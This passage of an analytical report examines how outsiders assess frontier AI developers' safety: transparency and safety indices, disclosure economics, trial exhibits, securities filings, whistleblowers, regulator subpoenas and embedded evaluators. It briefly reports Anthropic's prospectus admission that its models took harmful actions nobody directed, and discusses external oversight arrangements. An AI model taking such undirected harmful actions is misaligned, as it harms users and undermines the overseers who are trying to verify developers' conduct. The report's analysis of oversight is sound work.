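The set of companies also changed. The average for the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 and brought the overall average down to 41. So about a third of the 17-point fall came from lower scores at the same companies, and most of the rest came from replacing companies with less transparent ones.

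Even the six-point figure combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16, while the other seven companies lost about 14 on average. Stricter indicators probably explain some of those losses, but not all. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Withdrawn disclosures like these are better evidence of growing secrecy than the averages, because they don't depend on how the team defined its indicators.

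A case study can therefore say that several large developers became less open between 2024 and 2025, but it should not cite 17 points as the size of the change. It should also give the edition's date, since the team does not appear to have published a newer one by early December 2026.

### The advantage of writing one's own report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can include unpublished information in their reports, and generally secretive companies may be less willing to write one.

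The team's data suggest that both are true. For 59 percent of the indicators about data, computing power and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. Outsiders could hardly have found some of this information, such as a company's organisation chart, which may not exist in any public document. The team also compared the two groups on six indicators that require a company to have made something public, such as a model's weights or a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 on these and the others 3.5, so the first group scored about a third higher instead of more than twice as high. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but much of the gap seems to come from who filled in the form.

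A zero can also mean that the searchers missed something. The team gave an AI agent the same search task for the six companies without reports of their own. On average, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the human team found information the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. The final reports combined both searches, but each had missed so much that some relevant documents are probably still missing.

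The scoring rules distinguish between information a company lacks and information it withholds. A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. A company that refuses to disclose the figure gets nothing, just like one that never mentions the subject. But a refusal can be evidence that the company has the information. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence, which called the information proprietary. Anthropic presumably has that information, although a sentence used 27 times may not be true of every item.

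### Thirty-seven indicators and seven graders

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades what companies do as well as what they disclose, which is harder than grading disclosure alone. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

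The institute's staff first gathered public evidence on every indicator, and in April 2026 they sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C in a domain means that the experts agreed or that one gave an A and another an F.

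| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | F | D- |
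| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | F | F |

These grades come from the scorecard, which gives OpenAI a C. The results section gives it a C+, but a C fits the institute's scale better. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, and the institute evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's 2.66 would otherwise have earned a B-. OpenAI therefore missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The scorecard shows its grade falling from a C+ in the previous edition, but a difference that small is no reason to think its practices got worse.

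The experts graded evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI's C therefore does not reflect the July attack on Hugging Face, and DeepSeek's F for risk assessment came before the outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned for a version of V4-Pro released in August. On 2 December the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition.

### What an F can mean

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, averaging 1.83 points against 0.58 for the others. The survey affects grades because answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and because the answers fill gaps in other domains. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, have not published whistleblower policies, but the experts could consider what they had told the institute privately or published on related subjects. As with the transparency index, though, companies with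 better practices may also be more willing to answer. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not, so answering doesn't guarantee a much higher grade.

The institute admits in its report that it is hard to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also cannot verify most company statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful. So a company that exaggerates in public may get a better grade than one that does the same work and says nothing.

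Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, which the experts had to judge mainly from the company's documents, where they found almost nothing to assess. It got a C- for current harms, which includes safety benchmarks that outsiders ran on its models, and one expert called its results stronger than expected. The two domains cover different things, so the grades needn't match. But the C- draws on measurements of Alibaba's models, while the F could mean either that Alibaba tested them poorly or that it tested them well and didn't publish the results.

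Mistral's last place is harder to attribute to missing information, because it also got an F for current harms. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, which it often lets users download and modify. The objection has some merit, since one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But Mistral could still have answered the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted the company "many, many times".

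The graders disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A company with no public channel for complaints may produce few public complaints, so the companies deserve little credit for the lack of reports. All three received an F for governance.

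The institute tried to make its comparisons fairer by giving the experts background on Chinese law. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments in public, perhaps partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. The experts could know that a company had filed a security assessment with the government, but they couldn't judge the assessment's quality.

The institute sometimes leaves a question out. For example, it does not grade spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The transparency index has an indicator on measures against theft, and eight of its 13 companies earned the point. The two decisions are compatible because describing security measures shows openness, but not whether the measures work. Leaving out such questions avoids penalising companies for ordinary secrecy, but the overall grade then doesn't reflect a practice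 that could matter a great deal.

### Why silence might mean bad news

Economists have a general argument for treating silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in separate papers in 1981. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom used the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. A sensible customer would ask why the salesman picked that chart and what he left out.

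Suppose that companies' safety records are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each company can prove its record at no cost. If nobody publishes, readers will assume every company is average and give each of them 50. Companies above 50 then gain by publishing. Once they do, readers know that the silent companies are between 0 and 50, and give each of them 25. Now every company above 25 gains by publishing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a record of 0 has no reason to publish, so readers can assume that any silent company has a record of 0.

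If AI companies always revealed good news about themselves, raters could score every missing answer as zero, and the scores would accurately reflect companies' practices as well as their disclosure. Some of the transparency results seem to fit this pattern. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested risks before release and published the results at launch. Companies can use high capability scores in their marketing, whereas Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits.

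### Costs and missing evidence

The argument fails if disclosure harms the company enough, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose that a company loses the equivalent of 10 points on the same scale by publishing, perhaps because rivals learn something from it. A company with a record of 20 would end up with 10 if it published. If all companies below 20 stay silent, readers will score each of them at the group's average of 10, so the company at 20 does equally well either way and every company above it publishes. If the loss rises to 30, the cutoff rises to 60. Every company below 60 then stays silent, including some that are slightly better than average, and readers who assume the worst will be badly wrong about many of them.

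Disclosure can do serious competitive harm to frontier developers. Google told the transparency index team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose the computing power behind their final training runs. Developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most computing power. Verrecchia's theory would predict this if the largest training runs hold the most valuable secrets. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show that frontier developers could be equally open without suffering more competitive harm than IBM did.

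Writing the documents is a much smaller obstacle. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries of training data that developers had published under EU rules. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus. In March 2026, the reviewers found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although EU law already required them. If small teams can write these summaries, the large companies can too, so competition and copyright lawsuits are probably bigger reasons why they haven't published any.

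Ronald Dye identified a different problem in 1985, which is that readers may not know whether a company has any evidence to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* compares this to listening to a witness without knowing how much the witness knows. A company with a bad test result can stay silent and look like one that never ran the test.

On the same scale, suppose that half of all companies have a test result and the rest have none, and that readers can't tell which are which. Companies with results below about 41 will then stay silent, because the silent group, made up of untested companies and those with poor results, also averages about 41, and publishing a lower result would gain them nothing. If readers know that 90 percent of companies have a result, the cutoff falls to about 24, because there are fewer untested companies to raise the silent group's average. Silence is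 therefore stronger evidence of a poor result when a company is more likely to have run the test.

This uncertainty is common in AI. No company in the transparency index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A large overlap would make the scores misleading, since the model might have seen the answers in training. The companies may have measured the overlap and disliked the result, or never measured it.

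Unravelling also requires an audience that notices when a company withholds information and holds it against the company. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Business customers may ask more questions before they build a product on another company's model. But the first group is small, and one of its four members, Amazon, scored only 39.

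### How much one silence reveals

Suppose an analyst is 60 percent sure that a company ran a particular safety test, and then finds that the company has published nothing about it. The more often companies that run such a test report it publicly, the more the analyst's confidence should fall.

Suppose that 60 of 100 similar companies ran the test and that 80 percent of those published their results. Then 48 published and 12 did not. The 40 companies that did not run the test had no results to publish, so 52 companies published none. Of those 52, 12 ran the test, so the chance that a company with no published results ran it is 12 in 52, or about 23 percent.

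If companies that run the test publish only 20 percent of the time, 12 of the 60 that ran it publish and 48 stay silent. The 40 that didn't run it are also silent, so the chance that a silent company ran the test is 48 in 88, or 55 percent. That is hardly lower than the 60 percent before the analyst looked. Silence is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a company didn't run the test when companies in the industry usually don't publish, though it is fairly strong evidence when they usually do.

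The calculation doesn't show whether the test went well. Suppose 45 of the 60 tests gave good results and 15 gave bad ones. If the 12 companies that withheld their results in the first case did so at random, about nine of them had good results. If only companies with bad results withheld them, none of the 12 did. The chance that a silent company ran the test is 23 percent either way, but a reader worried about dangerous models would want to know why the companies were silent.

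The publication rate is usually the hardest number to find. An analyst can estimate it from cases in which outsiders later learned what a company had done. For example, when the transparency index team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A reader who had assumed from their earlier silence on those indicators that they had nothing to disclose would often have been wrong. Rates also vary by subject, so an analyst should not apply the rate for capability tests to tests for dangerous behaviour.

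Missing results from the same company are seldom independent. If a company's lawyers forbid staff to discuss any safety test, one decision explains ten missing results, and an analyst can learn little more from all ten than from one. An analyst who treated each missing result as separate evidence that a test wasn't run could end up almost certain that the company had run none of them.

### Zero, unknown or a range

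Suppose a rating asks whether companies ran ten safety tests. Company A says that it ran five and did not run the other five. Company B publishes the results of four tests and doesn't mention the other six. The analyst again starts out 60 percent sure that a company ran any given test.

| Treatment of silence | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | 50% | 40% |
| Unknown, left out of the average | 50% | 100% |
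| Range of possible values | 50% | 40% to 100% |
| Estimate with publication rates of 80% and 20% | 50% | 54% and 73% |

Scoring missing information as zero is simple and gives companies a reason to publish. It is the right rule for an index of disclosure, because B disclosed less than A. But if the index is used to measure testing, the rule gives B the lowest score consistent with the facts. Readers could easily conclude that B ran fewer tests than A, though B may have run all ten.

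Leaving the unknown answers out of the average avoids that mistake but rewards secrecy. Company A could raise its score from 50 to 100 percent by deleting its five admissions. A rating that uses this rule should at least print the number of unknown answers next to each score.

Raters can also record what is missing without turning it into a score. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agent products and has 45 fields for each. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no information, which was the case in 227 of the 1,350 fields, although the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the number as 198. The label doesn't show whether a developer ran a test, and readers can decide how to interpret it. But they get no overall ranking, which is what many people mainly want from a rating.

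A range shows how much the missing answers could matter. B's score is lowest if it ran none of the six unmentioned tests and highest if it ran them all. A's score lies within that range, so the evidence doesn't show which company ran more tests. An analyst willing to make assumptions can narrow the range with the earlier calculation. At a publication rate of 80 percent, B probably ran between one and two of the six tests, for an expected total of 5.4. At 20 percent, it probably ran about three, for a total of 7.3. Both estimates put B ahead of A, reversing the ranking produced by scoring unmentioned tests as zero. The estimates depend heavily on the analyst's initial assumption of 60 percent, so anyone using them in a rating would have to publish the assumptions behind them.

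Ranges can be too wide to be useful. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers found no information for 64 percent of the safety-related fields on agents that browse the web. If raters scored each field as good or bad, the average browser agent's range would be 64 points wide out of 100, whatever the other fields contained. For chat agents, it would be 43 points wide. A ranking based on such ranges would have many ties, which would disappoint readers but be more accurate than a list that separates Z.ai from Alibaba by 0.01 points.

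For an index of safety practices, a range is the best of these methods. Raters could narrow it by asking each company which tests it had run, without asking for the results. Most companies could list their tests in an afternoon, and the list would reveal few secrets. But if a company listed a test and withheld the result, raters would know it had a result it wasn't sharing, so companies with bad results would have the most reason not to answer.

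## Trial exhibits, securities filings and insiders: evidence companies did not volunteer

A company can legally ignore a rating body's survey, but it has less choice when a court orders it to hand over emails or when it wants to sell shares to the American public. Current and former employees can also reveal what a company would have kept private. All three routes have added to what outsiders know about frontier developers, but each covers only some subjects.

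### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk contributed about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a young non-profit, and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit purpose. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the court had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether OpenAI's restructuring had violated it. This made private messages from OpenAI's first years relevant, so Musk's lawyers could demand them.

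The most revealing exhibits on the restructuring came from Brockman's diary, parts of which became public in January 2026. In late 2017, while the founders were arguing over a for-profit company, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had left out context, including Musk's own demand to control a for-profit. Emails OpenAI had published already showed that Musk had once favoured a for-profit. The diary also shows that one of the founders who stayed had moral doubts about going ahead without him, but it doesn't prove that there was a legal promise.

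The case also revealed much about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. The board had said only that Altman "was not consistently candid". In an October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony before trial), Ilya Sutskever, who had been on that board, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

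The jury saw Murati's deposition on video in May. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had described a similar episode in 2025, so the testimony mostly confirmed a known account, but it came from a named witness who risked prosecution for lying. It doesn't establish what the lawyers had said, and Murati now runs a competing company.

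Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, bringing the number of insiders with similar complaints to four. Their accounts overlap because the directors had relied partly on Sutskever's memo, which drew heavily on Murati's claims. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of those claims with the people involved. A case study should therefore treat the four as overlapping witnesses and look for the incidents that each saw at first hand.

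On 18 May the nine jurors found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal. The case ended before jurors could weigh the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* summarised the result as a finding that Altman and Brockman were not liable, which readers could easily misread as clearing them. The exhibits are genuine documents and the testimony is sworn, but no court has ruled on what they prove about the founders' conduct.

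### What the parties chose to fight about

Lawyers look for evidence that helps them win, and sometimes for evidence that hurts the other side's reputation. In settlement talks two days before the trial, Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk warned that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*. A litigant who wants to damage the other side's reputation has every reason to pick the most embarrassing line from a long diary. Readers usually see only the passages that the parties file or play in court, and the rest stays under a confidentiality order.

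The judge also narrowed the subject, making it clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The lawyers produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, but safety testing came up mainly where it bore on Altman's honesty. The record therefore covers OpenAI's founding years and the 2023 crisis in detail but contains little about how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models now.

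Some trial exhibits are more useful to historians than they were to the court. On the last day of testimony, Musk's lawyer objected that a trophy shaped like a golden donkey's backside was irrelevant, and the judge allowed only a photograph of it. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had helped award the trophy while leading an AI safety team at OpenAI. The recipient was an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety. The trophy has little bearing on the charitable trust dispute, but it is decent evidence that OpenAI's staff were already arguing with Musk about safety while he was there.

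### Anthropic's finances and computing commitments

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published the filing on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Until the filing was published, outsiders had to piece together the company's finances from its announcements and leaked investor documents. One such attempt, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, warned that none of its material was audited.

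The prospectus replaced much of this guesswork. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and a net loss of $104 billion. The net loss overstates the company's financial trouble because about nine-tenths of it was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising value made its convertible notes more expensive on paper. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

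Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compares this with an estimate of at least $518 billion over a decade, reported by Reuters in September, but cautions that the periods differ because part of the new total runs to 2045. Only $70.7 billion, or 8 percent, falls due in the year to September 2027, and this figure is the better one for near-term analysis. Neither the total nor the near-term figure shows how Anthropic will divide the computing power between training new models, running experiments and answering customers.

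Some smaller disclosures would have been almost impossible to get any other way. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and suggests that these customers probably include rival developers training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic also reported that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Like Anthropic's earlier eightfold figure for the second quarter, this measures code volume and probably overstates the productivity gain.

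### Three versions of a warning

The most important safety disclosure in the prospectus concerned AI's role in Anthropic's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three public versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Pearl, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered*). On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

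Zinner explains that the policy requires as much progress in one year as Anthropic would expect in two at its baseline rate, and that automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough. Anthropic can meet the requirement by either observing such a pace or expecting it, and it relied on expectation. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

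The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gave Anthropic's uncertain view that the model did not meet the threshold. The two documents are compatible because the card covers a released model and the filing gives a forecast. METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace makes the forecast more believable, but readers can't check it. A case study can cite the filing as evidence that Anthropic officially expected AI to double its rate of progress, but not as proof that AI had already done so.

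Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This is probably the clearest case of a legally required disclosure revealing something that a company's voluntary safety reporting had not yet covered. A company selling shares can be liable if its prospectus omits an important fact, so its lawyers have to keep the document current. It is much harder to sue over a slow update to a policy page.

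Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei called this a proactive step to meet a higher standard and denied that any incident had prompted it. The timing is consistent with a response to the threshold, but the account doesn't establish that as the reason.

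### What SpaceX's filing revealed about xAI and Anthropic

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026 and in May filed publicly to sell shares. xAI had been a private company with little published about its accounts. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI segment made $12.7 billion of capital investments in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX's total for that quarter was $10.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, so AI accounted for about three-quarters of it.

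Grok's revenue is harder to isolate. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company recast its past accounts to include both xAI and the social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025. The AI segment therefore includes advertising revenue. SpaceX also reported X and Grok subscriptions as a single figure of $365 million, so an analyst cannot tell how much people paid for the chatbot and how much for the social network.

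Five months before Anthropic's own prospectus became public, SpaceX's filing also revealed that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. By October the deals had grown to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Researchers studying secretive companies should also read their suppliers' filings, where even a developer that never sells shares can appear.

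Companies also revise filings before the public sees them. The data company PitchBook reviewed an earlier draft of SpaceX's IPO filing, which put the cost of building two computing clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure SpaceX later deleted. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates from it that Anthropic's payments would repay the investment in under a month. This is hard to believe, because Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would take more than 16 months to cover what SpaceX's AI segment invested between January 2025 and March 2026. That total may include equipment Anthropic doesn't use, but the deleted figure probably leaves out the chips, which usually cost far more than the building around them. SpaceX may have deleted the figure because it was commercially sensitive or because readers would misunderstand it.

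### What investors need to know, and what they don't

Securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. The resulting disclosures are excellent evidence about revenue, large contracts and control of the company. They contain much less about a failed safety test that cost the company nothing and led to no lawsuit, even if an evaluator would find that failure more worrying than poor quarterly results.

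The sections on risk need particular care. Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over more than 90 pages. SpaceX's risk factors took up 37 pages, according to a count cited in NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The difference is poor evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous, because a company has little to lose by warning of something remote, and the warning may protect it if investors later sue. News coverage emphasised Anthropic's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly while trying to sound like a normal company. Both readings are possible because the prospectus had to both reassure investors and warn them.

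Statements about what has happened are better evidence than warnings about what may happen. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already occurred, so lawyers have a reason to distinguish the two carefully. In its first risk factor, Anthropic admits that its models have already behaved in unintended ways and taken harmful actions that nobody directed. The change on 2 November, from a warning that it might miss an acceleration to an admission that it had missed one, is valuable for the same reason.

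The SEC does not check whether everything in a filing is true, and the front page of SpaceX's filing carries the standard notice that the commission has not ruled on its accuracy. But SEC staff do ask questions, and companies often add information in response. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* found that Anthropic's table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the October publication, until the company filled it in on 2 November. Outsiders can't yet tell whether SEC staff had pressed for it. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after finishing a review, so later researchers may be able to find out.

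### Employees who speak

Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk that employees who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management. Outsiders would probably learn of that loss of trust from the employees, if their contracts allowed them to speak and they could afford to.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreements barred people from mentioning that they existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to take back shares. Vox then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to do so and bore his signature, though a signature doesn't prove that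 he had read every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. The episode is a good model for using insiders, since a former employee led reporters to the issue and documents then showed what the contracts allowed.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because such laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to prevent criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

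Other companies had used similar terms. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's early exit agreements had contained them, and said it would not enforce them. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy promised that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns the same year.

California's SB 53 has since made part of this a legal duty. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to file a report. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who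 finds a problem may have to rely on older laws about reporting crimes. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not conversations with journalists or outside evaluators, which matters given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Once a company sells shares to the public, federal law also forbids it to retaliate against staff who report suspected securities fraud. That law might now protect an xAI engineer who reported that SpaceX had misled investors about Grok's safeguards. It would not protect an engineer who reported terrible safeguards if SpaceX had told investors nothing false about them.

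### Those who stay silent

Insiders who speak publicly tend to be more alarmed than their colleagues, or better able to withstand a lawsuit and a damaged career. Suppose 100 people leave a company, of whom 20 think it reckless and 80 are content. If a quarter of the critics and one in forty of the others speak publicly, reporters will hear from five critics and two defenders, although most of those who left were content. If a non-disparagement agreement then silences four of the five critics, reporters will hear from one critic and two defenders, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

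Testimony from insiders is therefore better for establishing that something happened than for measuring opinion inside a company. One credible engineer with a document can show that managers ignored a warning. It would take more than ten critical interviews to establish that most staff agree, partly because people on safety teams have more reason than sales staff to talk about risk.

### Why a subpoena may produce nothing public

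Regulators could in principle gather better evidence than any of these sources provides. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

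The public may never see the documents that companies are compelled to supply in an FTC investigation. Federal law keeps them confidential and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would fight demands much harder if their rivals could read the answers. If the FTC's staff find no violation, they can close the case without publishing an explanation. If a company settles, the agency publishes a complaint with its allegations and an order with the company's new duties, but not the underlying documents. Exhibits would normally become public only if the dispute went to court, and even then a judge could seal trade secrets.

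The FTC had already sent OpenAI a long list of questions in 2023. The public knows the questions because the Washington Post obtained a copy, but it doesn't know OpenAI's answers. The agency can also demand information for a general study, which more often ends in a public report. It used that power in January 2024 to question Anthropic, OpenAI and their cloud partners about their investments in one another, and its staff published their findings a year later. The 2026 demands belong to an enforcement investigation, so there is no reason to expect a similar report, and silence from the agency would not show that it found nothing wrong.

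## The 2026 dispute over embedded evaluators, and what the law requires

A regulator can demand documents from a developer but usually has to keep them confidential. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with employee-like access, can publish, but only what their agreement with the developer allows. A public dispute over these agreements began in autumn 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators independence before anyone had settled what independence meant.

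### The September promises

Dario Amodei was the first to promise embedded evaluators, in a September essay that called for slower development of advanced models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to the evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

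Anthropic then named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before working out what Faculty could see or how it would report. The choice was a little surprising, since METR had already done this kind of work at Anthropic in March. Accenture also sells services built on Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

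OpenAI published its own wishes for safety assessments on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered four areas and seven principles, one of which was time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if it were published before it was fixed. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company's public statements were misleading, because the company can correct those the same day.

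More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators asked, at a minimum, for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Who controls publication

On 13 October Reuters reported that the two companies had privately been asking for much more control. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. One person said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

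The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an engineer is less likely to mention a buried test result while a colleague listens. A ban on working for two developers would rule out exercises like METR's four-company pilot, and qualified evaluators are scarce.

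A waiting period would do less damage. Charnock and colleagues point out that some senior American bank examiners cannot accept paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. They argue that, with strong enough rules, an evaluator could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts. Both companies were describing their positions in mid-October, so their replies don't contradict the sources' account of 5 October. Those sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential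 information without the developer's consent.

### The terms at Anthropic

Two days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

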